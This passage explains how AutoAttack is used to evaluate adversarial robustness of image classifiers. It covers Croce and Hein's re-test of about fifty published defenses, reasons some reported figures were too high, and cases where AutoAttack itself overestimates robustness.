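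APGD and FAB start from random points, and Square Attack chooses its squares at random, so two runs can give different results. By default, the code picks a new random seed for each attack. The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard repeated the standard test with four seeds on each of four models, using one Tesla V100 graphics processor per run:

| Dataset and norm | Network | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Time per run |
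|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, l∞ | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

A standard deviation of 0.016 points is less than two images out of 10,000, so differences of a tenth of a point between models are too large to be due to the seed, at least for ordinary robust networks. When Melis and colleagues removed the random starts altogether, the full ensemble's result changed by at most one image in 1,000 on the three ordinary networks.

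The running times fit the query estimate. The two WideResNet-28-10 models are about the same size. By the estimate, the more robust one should need 25% more queries, and it took 28% longer. The ImageNet run was short because the network is small and easy to attack, and because the leaderboard uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images instead of all 50,000 in the validation set.

### Shortened runs

Researchers often shorten a full run because it can take most of a day. Wang's CIFAR tests used a quarter of the images, 40 steps per attack and no FAB, and gave figures about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. If the other settings were standard, each surviving image took about 5,800 queries instead of 9,700, and the whole test needed about 15% of the usual computation. Most of the saving came from using fewer images. Cutting the steps saved 1,200 queries per surviving image, less than half of what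 leaving out FAB saved.

Using fewer images makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the result on a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set typically differs from the full result by about 0.8 points. That is more than the error Wang attributes to the shorter attacks. Using fewer steps can only weaken the attacks on average, so it raises the measured robustness.

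Much shorter runs can give similar results on ordinary models. In a side study of how robustness differs between classes, the RobustBench maintainers ran only targeted APGD with DLR, using three target classes and 20 iterations each. This used 120 queries per surviving image, about an eightieth of the standard number, and the results differed from those of the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average.

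Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons between models, since all the models went through the same test. This is reasonable for models with similar defenses. The argument is less convincing when a new defense makes the gradient harder to follow, as Wang's does, because an attack may then need more steps to succeed. Cutting the steps would raise the new defense's score more than those of the models it is compared with.

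## The 2020 re-test of about fifty published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models, and ran adapted versions on several randomized models. They compared each result with the robust accuracy reported in the defense's paper. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. Most figures fell by only a few points, but about a quarter fell by more than ten, and some models had no robustness.

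### The models and the comparison

The models came from 35 papers, most of them published at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences since 2018. Of the deterministic models, 43 were designed for l∞ robustness and six for l2 robustness. Thirty-six of these classified CIFAR-10 images, nine MNIST, two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet. Croce and Hein attacked every model at the radius used in its paper.

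Croce and Hein downloaded 42 of the 49 networks, got another four from the networks' designers, and trained the last three using the designers' code. They left out the defenses of several other researchers, who didn't reply or had neither a model nor code to offer.

AutoAttack ran on the full test set of 10,000 images for every dataset except ImageNet, where it ran on 1,000 validation images. One image therefore changes the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, or had reported a figure for a different network trained in the same way, so a drop of a few tenths of a point may not mean much.

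The first version of the paper covered only 33 deterministic models, 13 of which had drops of more than ten points. The largest drop among the 16 models added later was 9.15 points, so adding them lowered the share of models with drops above ten points from 39% to 27%.

### How far the figures fell

| AutoAttack's result compared with the reported figure | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Higher, by 0.03 points | 1 |
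| Lower by less than 1 point | 4 |
| Lower by 1 to 3 points | 15 |
| Lower by 3 to 5 points | 8 |
| Lower by 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Lower by 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Lower by more than 30 points | 8 |

The median drop was 3.92 points and the mean was 10.6. The mean is much higher because 11 models lost at least 23 points. Another 36 models changed by less than ten points, with an average drop of 3.2. Only two models fell in between, and one of those had reported only 15.5%, so it could hardly have lost more.

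The ten models below show the range. The radius is 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Defense | Accuracy on unaltered images | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues: adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Qin and colleagues: training that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | −0.03 |
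| Mądry and colleagues: adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020): new training loss, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% | 11.52 |
| Zhang and Xu: adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang, second network: bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
| Mustafa and colleagues: restricted hidden features | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 |
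| Pang and colleagues (2020): new training loss alone | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | 31.40 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019): ensemble of three diverse networks, ε = 0.02 | 91.22% | 34.0% | 1.02% | 32.98 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues: kernel-based mapping of features, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% | 64.25 |

(Mądry and colleagues' 47.04% belongs to a network they released. Their paper gives 45.8% for a very similar one.)

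Six models ended at about 1% or below. Four are in the table, and the other two are a second ensemble by Pang and colleagues and a defense by Chan and colleagues that regularizes the network's gradients. Croce and Hein had to train three of the re-tested networks themselves, including those for the Taghanaki and Chan defenses, so the largest drop in the re-test was measured on a network they trained, not the original.

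AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of every network except Qin and colleagues', for which its figure was higher by three images out of 10,000. Qin and colleagues had attacked their network with 180 restarts of PGD, which takes more than seven times as much computation as AutoAttack on an image that withstands every attack. Alayrac and colleagues had tested their network just as heavily, and its figure fell by only 0.27 points. The figure for every other CIFAR-10 model at this radius fell by at least 2.45 points.

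The size of the drop also varied with the dataset and norm. The five CIFAR-10 models trained for l2 robustness had a median drop of 0.87 points, and the nine MNIST models had a median of 2.79. All four models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet lost between 5 and 10 points, but four models are too few to conclude that researchers tested less carefully on datasets with many classes.

For four of the networks there was a harder comparison than the designers' own tests. Mądry and colleagues' networks and those trained with TRADES had become standard targets, and public lists recorded the lowest robust accuracy that anyone had achieved on them, often with a great deal of computation. Croce and Hein quote the records as they stood in 2020:

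| Network | Lowest public figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.25% | 88.50% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.33% | 92.81% |

Without any tuning, AutoAttack came within one image of the record on both CIFAR-10 networks and set a new record on the TRADES network for MNIST.

### Which attacks lowered the figures

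Targeted APGD with the DLR loss gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported on 45 of the 49 models. The four exceptions were three MNIST models and Qin and colleagues' network. Targeted FAB gave a lower robust accuracy than reported on 39 models, APGD with cross-entropy on 21, and Square Attack on 17, including all nine MNIST models.

Targeted DLR alone would also have exposed all 13 large failures, since it lowered each of those figures by more than ten points. The cross-entropy results divide the 13 roughly in half, which suggests that the original tests went wrong in two different ways.

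On six of the models, a single run of APGD with cross-entropy lowered the reported robust accuracy by 12 to 34 points. These were the defenses by Mustafa, Chan and Taghanaki, the two ensembles by Pang and colleagues, and a network with a discontinuous activation function. In Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD and APGD, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also gave a lower robust accuracy than reported on all six, at every step size tried. On Taghanaki and colleagues' model it gave between 20% and 21%, compared with the reported 64.25%. The original attacks on these models must have been weak by the standards of the time, perhaps because they used too few iterations or because of a mistake in the code.

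On another six models, APGD with cross-entropy gave a *higher* robust accuracy than the original paper. The designers had apparently run this kind of attack competently, and they needed a different loss, not a better step size, to avoid overestimating robustness. The remaining model, Kim and Wang's, belongs with this group because cross-entropy lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, while targeted DLR lowered it by 21.

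### How the ranking changed

The re-test included 25 CIFAR-10 models at an l∞ radius of 8/255, enough to compare the reported order with the measured one. These were the leading models according to their own papers:

| Model | Rank by reported figure | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 3 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 4 | 16 |
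| Wang and Zhang, first network | 5 | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 6 | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 7 | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 8 | 19 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 9 | 2 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 10 | 11 |

Of the five models with the highest reported figures, only Carmon and colleagues' stayed in the top 15. Mądry and colleagues' network, the oldest of the 25, used plain adversarial training and rose from 17th place to 10th. Seven models had reported more than its reported 47.04% but measured less than its re-tested 44.04%. Six are in the table above, and the seventh, by Ding and colleagues, fell from 47.18% to 41.44%.

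Nearly all of the changes in ranking came from the failed defenses, the nine models with drops of more than ten points. Without them, none of the other 16 models moves by more than three places. The reported figures for those 16 were too high by similar amounts, so their order was mostly right.

The re-test also showed less progress in the field than the reported figures had suggested. The highest reported figure, 68.7%, would have put its model almost 22 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, the best model was a different one that used a different method, and it led by 15.5 points. The best model trained without extra images, Rice and colleagues' network, was 9.4 points ahead of Mądry and colleagues'.

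### What the failed defenses had in common

The designers of the six models that ended near zero had variously restricted the network's hidden features, regularized its gradients, changed the training loss or made the members of an ensemble differ from each other. Pang and colleagues' new loss gave a robust accuracy of 0.00% by itself and 43.48% with adversarial training, about the same as Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training alone. The two groups' networks differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that the new loss contributed much.

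Five other models failed in a more uniform way: the two networks by Wang and Zhang and those by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Kim and Wang. All five used some form of adversarial training and kept part of their robustness, falling from a reported 57% to 69% to between 26.93% and 36.64%. They are not fully independent, because the first three papers share an author.

Those three papers also share a technique, which is to soften or alter the label as well as the image. Adversarial training normally labels an altered image of a frog as 100% frog. Zhang and Wang's defense uses label smoothing, which might change that to 90% frog and spread the other 10% over the remaining classes. According to *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), the defense also, unusually, alters a whole batch of training images together, so that their features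 move as far as possible from those of the original batch. The paper discusses gradient masking, which affected this defense, as a known danger of adversarial training.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation for why attacks failed on this group. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one for the highest wrong logit and one for the correct logit:

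∇(z_max − z_y) = ∇z_max − ∇z_y.

If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, which may not lead to a misclassification. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the correct logit by 3 and the highest wrong logit by 1. The gap between them shrinks by 2, so the attack keeps brightening the pixel until it reaches the limit, but the gap may stop shrinking before it closes. Darkening the pixel would have raised both logits, and the wrong class might eventually have overtaken the correct one.

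To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues took the input values where the two parts of the loss disagreed. They summed the gradient sizes separately for the values where each part outweighed the other, then divided the larger sum by the smaller. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this ratio was much higher for some defenses than for an ordinary adversarially trained network. They then ran 20 steps of PGD with only one part of the loss at a time. On the ordinary network this weakened the attack, as expected, because it ignored half of the information. On the defenses by Zhang and Wang, Wang and Zhang, Zhang and Xu, and Kim and Wang, raising the wrong logit alone fooled the classifier more often than using the full margin loss. In one example from Zhang and Xu's defense, the attack could succeed by making the correct logit larger.

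Croce and Hein's figures fit this explanation. APGD with the margin loss lowered the reported robustness of these five models by only 3 to 9 points, even with five restarts, while targeted DLR lowered it by 21 to 37.

Researchers disagree about how much label smoothing is to blame. Ma and colleagues call it one of the major causes of imbalanced gradients. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) disputes that imbalance is the full explanation, but concludes from its experiments that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness and makes gradient attacks get stuck at poor local solutions. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) tested the idea by building a deliberately flawed defense, in which label smoothing masks the gradient during adversarial training. This defense behaved much like Zhang and Wang's feature scattering. The study also found that moderate smoothing can improve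 robustness and only too much is harmful, so label smoothing alone isn't a sign that a defense has failed.

The imbalance in Kim and Wang's defense is also hard to explain by labels alone. According to Ma and colleagues, the method stops altering a training image once its loss passes a threshold, so the network trains on milder adversarial examples than usual, yet it shows the same imbalance.

High accuracy on unaltered images was a warning sign that could be seen without running any attack. Eight of the CIFAR-10 models trained for l∞ robustness labeled more than 90% of unaltered images correctly, and all eight lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy in the re-test. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and these defenses seemed to have avoided most of that loss. High accuracy is no longer a useful warning sign, because leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench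 now label about 93% of unaltered images correctly and more than 71% under AutoAttack.

### What held up

The most robust CIFAR-10 models all used adversarial training or a variation on it. Extra training data helped most. Carmon and colleagues (59.53%) and Alayrac and colleagues (56.03%) added unlabeled images, and Hendrycks and colleagues (54.92%) first trained their network on another dataset. Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% on the standard training images, mainly by stopping before the network began to overfit to its adversarial examples. TRADES reached 53.08% at the almost identical radius of 0.031.

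Methods that reduce the computation needed for adversarial training also kept most of their reported robustness. Three of them had robust accuracies of 44.83%, 43.21% and 41.47%, all within three points of Mądry and colleagues' network. Their reported figures were 2.9 to 4.7 points too high, much like those of the methods that use more computation.

Croce and Hein noticed that larger networks weren't necessarily more robust. The model that scored 43.21% was a ResNet-18, a small network, while the one that scored 41.47% was a far larger WideResNet-34-10. Alayrac and colleagues' network and Carmon and colleagues' had both learned from unlabeled images, but the first had 106 layers and the second had 28. The models in these comparisons also differed in training method, so the results don't show that size is useless.

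On MNIST, the top two networks, both trained for provable certificates, had robust accuracies of 93.96% and 92.83%. The TRADES network came third with 92.81%, two images behind second place.

### The randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also made nine comparisons on randomized models from three papers, all on CIFAR-10. For two of the papers, their attack averaged gradients to counter the randomness.

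| Defense | ε | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shi and Osher, ensemble | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |
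| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 24.6 |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% | 21.6 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% | 8.2 |

AutoAttack's figure was lower in all nine comparisons, and by more than ten points in seven of them. The randomized models did worse as a group than the deterministic ones, with a median drop of 22.6 points. But six of the nine comparisons come from a single paper, so the median is weak evidence about randomized defenses in general.

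Yang and colleagues' defense hides random pixels and then reconstructs the image. It is slow to run, so Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images. Even with adversarial training, it was far less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. The ensemble by Wang, Shi and Osher was the only randomized defense tested at 8/255 to score higher than that network.

JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is a classifier that can also generate images. It can refine an input with a number of random steps before classifying it, and each version is named for the number of steps it uses, such as JEM-10. Ten steps raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 19.8% to 47.6% in the reported figures, but only from 6.36% to 9.92% in the re-test, so most of the apparent benefit came from the refinement interfering with the original attack. The true benefit may be smaller still, because Croce and Hein made their adversarial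 examples on JEM-0 and reused them on the other two versions, and an attack aimed directly at JEM-10 might have succeeded on more images. The reported figures are approximate because the JEM paper showed its results as plots and Croce and Hein had to extrapolate from its tables.

### Models added after the paper

Croce and Hein kept adding models to the tables in their code documentation until September 2021, when the RobustBench leaderboard replaced them. The CIFAR-10 table for l∞ gained 19 models that weren't in the paper, 17 of which had a reported robust accuracy. For 12 of these, the reported figure was within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's, presumably because the designers had started to run AutoAttack themselves. The other five dropped by 0.85 to 69.87 points. The largest drop, from 71.22% to 1.35%, was for a defense by Jin and Rinard, and it exceeded that of every CIFAR-10 model in the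 original re-test.

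## What the re-test did and did not show

An attack can prove that a network is less robust than its designers reported, but it cannot establish how robust the network is. The re-test therefore showed that many published figures were too high, but its own figures may be too high as well. For this reason, Croce and Hein asked for AutoAttack to be used as a minimum test.

### What a successful attack proves

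For every image on which AutoAttack succeeds, it produces a counterexample that anyone can check and that is valid however the attack found it. Mustafa and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 32.32%, but AutoAttack fooled their network on all but 28 of the 10,000 test images, so the earlier figure was too high regardless of how the attack was designed.

For a given network and set of images, the reported figure and AutoAttack's are both upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to the true value. Croce and Hein could therefore fairly conclude that AutoAttack would almost always have given a better estimate than the original tests. The drop from the reported figure to AutoAttack's is also the minimum error in the reported figure. Carmon and colleagues' figure, for example, was at least 2.97 points too high.

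This reasoning is weaker where the network or the images changed. A counterexample for one of the three networks that Croce and Hein trained themselves doesn't strictly apply to the original network. For randomized models, the evidence is only statistical, because a single error may not recur on the next run.

Upper bounds alone can't prove which of two networks is more robust. Carmon and colleagues' network scored 59.53% and Hendrycks and colleagues' scored 54.92%, but a stronger attack might lower the first figure below the second. A proof would require a lower bound for one network that exceeds the upper bound for the other.

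### A network with a proven lower bound

One MNIST network in the re-test has such a lower bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained it with a method that makes robustness easier to certify (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2019). The method includes interval bound propagation, which uses the range of values each pixel can take to compute the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.7. The ranges at the last layer show whether the correct class is guaranteed to get the highest score.

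At ε = 0.3, the network's robust accuracy is between 93.32%, the certified lower bound, and 93.96%, the upper bound from AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figure is therefore at most 0.64 points too high, or 64 images out of 10,000. The reported figure of 96.38% was between 2.42 and 3.06 points too high, so AutoAttack removed at least 79% of the overestimate.

The certificate also proves that Zhang and colleagues' network is the most robust of the nine at this radius, because the next-best MNIST network scored 92.83% under AutoAttack, below the certified 93.32%.

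This is strong evidence about one network, but most of the others can't be checked with certificates. A certified figure depends on the certifying method, just as an attacked figure depends on the attack, so a low certified figure may reflect the method more than the network. Zhang and colleagues trained another MNIST network using interval bounds alone and certified it in three ways at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds left 10.68% of the test images uncertified, while two methods that are usually more precise left 65.26% and 97.77%.

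On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues certified 33.06% of the test images for their best network. This proves that the network is more robust than Wang and Zhang's two networks, which scored 29.35% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues' network has no comparable certificate, so its AutoAttack score of 59.53% can't be checked this way.

### The k-winners-take-all defense

AutoAttack was much less accurate on the defense by Xiao and colleagues, which uses a discontinuous activation function. In each layer, this function keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead as they moved an image in a random direction. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient describes only the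 small flat stretch around the current image, so it can't guide an attack over longer distances.

Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for the re-tested network, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, allowing up to 20 times as many queries in total. This left a robust accuracy of 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 20.44% for the standard Square Attack on the full test set. Even with some sampling error from using 500 images, AutoAttack's figure was probably more than twice the true robust accuracy.

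Croce and Hein use this defense to show the value of a varied ensemble, since Square Attack revealed the defense's weakness when the gradient-based attacks struggled. They are right, but showing that a defense is weak is much easier than measuring how robust it is.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different k-winners-take-all network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random changes to the image to estimate the average slope over a wider area. The attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%, but it could require about two million evaluations of the network per image, roughly 200 times AutoAttack's full budget.

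In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the network that Tramèr and colleagues had broken and got 5.40%. Their own program, which searches automatically for a good combination of attacks and losses, got 2.31%. AutoAttack's figure was only about five points too high on this network, so its error on networks with this activation function is not always as large as it was on the re-tested one.

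AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness by much more. On another adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, at only ε = 4/255, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy at 64.91% and the search program measured it at 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. The two earlier figures were close because the attacks had all stopped too early, so their agreement was not evidence that either was accurate.

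### Accuracy on ordinary robust networks

Most of the re-tested networks use smooth or nearly smooth functions and some form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack's figures for these networks are probably close to their true robust accuracy. The best evidence is that years of public attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES had produced figures only slightly below AutoAttack's. Yao and colleagues' search program also came within 0.08 points of AutoAttack on five leading adversarially trained networks, including Carmon and colleagues'. This is weaker evidence because every attack the program chose for those five networks was a variation of APGD and could fail on the same inputs.

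### Defenses that experts also broke by hand

The re-test included four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke with hand-designed attacks. The set-ups differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison of the methods.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Attack by hand | Differences in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 0.16% | different networks |
| Pang and colleagues (2019), diverse ensemble | 0.00% | 0% | ε = 0.02 for AutoAttack, 0.01 by hand |
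| Pang and colleagues (2020), new loss alone | 0.00% | under 0.5% | nearly identical radii |
| ME-Net (Yang and colleagues) | 18.2% | 15% | possibly different networks |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% | possibly different networks |

AutoAttack did as well as the experts, Tramèr and colleagues, against the network trained with Pang and colleagues' 2020 loss. The network's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which makes attacks that use cross-entropy fail. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a new loss that pulls the network's features toward the point representing each wrong class. AutoAttack succeeded with targeted DLR, which ignores the scale of the logits.

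The hand-made attack on the 2019 ensemble was more impressive because it needed a radius of only 0.01, rather than 0.02. But an attack that succeeds at 0.01 also succeeds at 0.02, so both methods correctly showed that the ensemble had no robustness at the larger radius.

The results for ME-Net, the defense that hides random pixels and reconstructs the image, show that expert attacks also give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. AutoAttack's estimate was about three points higher than the experts' for the standard version and about six points lower for the adversarially trained one. Both groups averaged gradients to cancel out the randomness, and this seems to have mattered most. Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% robust accuracy on the standard version without averaging and 15% with it.

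AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was therefore clearly too high on only one of the four defenses. Tramèr and colleagues judge it more harshly, writing that it only partly succeeded on two of the defenses they had broken completely. They don't name the two defenses. One must be k-winners-take-all. The other may be the 2020 loss, because its adversarially trained version kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they report no attack of their own on that version.

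### Were dozens of defenses broken?

It would be easy to summarize the re-test by saying that it broke dozens of defenses. Whether this is true depends on what counts as broken. The 49 deterministic models came from 32 papers:

| Meaning of "broken" | Models | Papers with at least one such model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's figure is lower than the reported one | 48 | 31 |
| The drop is more than 10 points | 13 | 10 |
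| The drop is more than 30 points | 8 | 7 |
| Robust accuracy is about 1% or less | 6 | 5 |

AutoAttack broke "dozens" of defenses only if any drop in robust accuracy counts as a break. By that standard, it also broke Carmon and colleagues' network, which was the most robust CIFAR-10 model at its radius. With a threshold of ten points, 12 of the 35 papers qualify, including two of the three on randomized defenses. It would be fair to say that about a dozen defenses had badly overstated results. Some of those still had real robustness, so fewer were worthless.

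A three-point drop is far from a collapse. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost exactly three points and kept 94% of its reported robust accuracy. Some small drops may come partly from the choice of test images. If a paper measured a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 random images, the typical sampling error would be 1.6 points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. But chance can't explain the overall pattern, because it would have raised about as many figures as it lowered, and only one of the 49 rose.

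The 27% of models with large drops is also a poor estimate of the rate among all published defenses. Croce and Hein call their evaluation the largest independent one they know of, but not an exhaustive survey. It left out defenses whose designers shared neither a model nor code. Those defenses might have failed more often, since outsiders could not easily check them, but the re-test has no data on this. The sample included two papers, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Kim and Wang, that the ICLR 2020 conference had rejected, and both had drops of more than 20 points.

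### What the re-test left open

Croce and Hein explain how a fixed step size or cross-entropy can weaken an attack in general, but they don't diagnose each failed evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues did this for their thirteen defenses, which is more useful than a final score to a researcher who wants to avoid the same mistakes. The designers of the 2019 ensemble had tested it with several similar gradient attacks, using only ten iterations and a step of ε/10, so an attack starting from the original image could barely reach the edge of the allowed set. Tripling the step size lowered robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 48% to 26%. Using 250 iterations lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back toward the original, lowered it to 0%.

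The re-test also gives weaker evidence about ideas than about particular networks. Croce and Hein write that it shows which recent ideas are effective, but the networks also differ in size, training data and training method. A fairer test trains the same network with and without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues had such a comparison for ME-Net. A ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone had a robust accuracy of over 40%, and adding ME-Net lowered it to 32%. The idea still had some merit, since a classifier trained on ME-Net's reconstructed images, without adversarial training, kept at least 10% robust accuracy against every attack they tried, even when they removed the reconstruction step. They caution that a failed evaluation doesn't show that a technique has no merit.

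The re-test attacked nearly every network under only one norm and one radius, the ones its designers had chosen. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. For example, a high score doesn't show that a network can handle rotated or color-shifted images.

Five of the nine defenses that were broken by hand but are missing from the re-test try to detect and reject adversarial inputs. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to these defenses because it checks only for a wrong answer, and a successful attack on them must also avoid rejection.

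Finally, the re-test couldn't show how well AutoAttack would work on future defenses. Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of DLR and FAB partly by comparing attacks on the same models that appear in their results. This doesn't weaken any counterexample, but the study never tested the final ensemble on a wholly new set of defenses. The designers of the tested models also couldn't have optimized against AutoAttack, because it didn't exist yet. Tramèr and colleagues warn that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Once AutoAttack was public, designers could do this by accident, by keeping whichever changes raised their score, and AutoAttack did overestimate the robustness of some later defenses.

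## Defenses on which AutoAttack reads too high

AutoAttack overestimates robustness when all four of its attacks miss adversarial examples. Both APGD attacks and FAB use the network's gradient, so a defense that makes the gradient unhelpful can cause all three to fail. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but it is often too weak to find the examples the others miss. In published defenses, the cause has been a zero or discontinuous gradient, random outputs, a long computation before each classification, a gradient that looks normal but misdirects the search, or a combination of these.

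### Zero and discontinuous gradients

A defense that rounds an image's color values makes the gradient zero, so APGD stays at its random starting point and FAB has no direction to follow toward the decision boundary. Only Square Attack can still make progress. Discontinuous networks, such as k-winners-take-all, hinder the gradient-based attacks in a similar way.

Testers usually get around rounding with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used. AutoAttack can't apply BPDA by itself, because someone has to find the step that blocks the gradient and choose a replacement for it.

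In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) show how much BPDA can matter. They tested a defense that compresses each image as a JPEG file, on a network with an extra layer that distorts its output scores. APGD can't compute a gradient through the compression, so they made adversarial examples on the undefended network and tried them on the defended one. Robust accuracy on 100 images was 51% with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR. An attack that used BPDA for both the compression and the extra layer lowered it to 1%. They didn't run Square Attack, so the full ensemble might have lowered accuracy further than APGD alone.

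Combining losses protects AutoAttack against some zero gradients. For example, defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network so that its probabilities saturate. In the same experiments, the defense's robust accuracy was 99% under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR.

### Randomness in the forward pass

Randomness in the defense makes the measured loss noisy as well as the gradient, so APGD may halve its step size or keep the wrong image as its best because of one unlucky measurement. Square Attack relies on small improvements in the score, which noise can hide or falsely produce.

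AutoAttack's version for randomized models averages 20 gradients per step, which may not be enough. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who modified the code in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that AutoAttack runs the model only once to check whether an altered image fools it. It might therefore keep an image that succeeded by luck and that the model might classify correctly on the next run.

One of AutoAttack's largest known failures is on "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The defense makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and feeds them to one network. Several layers of the network each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax shifts each layer's scores so that its top class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is the third highest of its shifted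 scores. Only a few layers determine that score at a time, so when an attack changes their predictions, other layers can probably determine it instead.

The defense looked convincing because it kept high accuracy on unaltered images and did well under AutoAttack. When an attack with no size limit pushed a blank image towards the class "cat", the result also had catlike features. This was a sign of meaningful gradients, which researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

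Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested it at ε = 8/255. The group included Croce and Hein. They trained the defense with its published code, attacked 100 images per dataset and averaged ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
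| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of the tuned PGD and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 figure was about 50 points too high. The largest single improvement on that dataset came from attacking a copy of the network that averages the layers' predictions instead of combining them with CrossMax. Adversarial examples made on this copy fooled the real defense more often than examples made on the defense itself, so CrossMax was masking the gradient. Even plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps helped average out the noise. The adapted APGD averaged 100 gradients per step, five times as many as AutoAttack's randomized version, and averaging more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

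Hand-made attacks can have errors too. The first version of this re-test gave wrong results because a bug allowed changes up to ten times the allowed size. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

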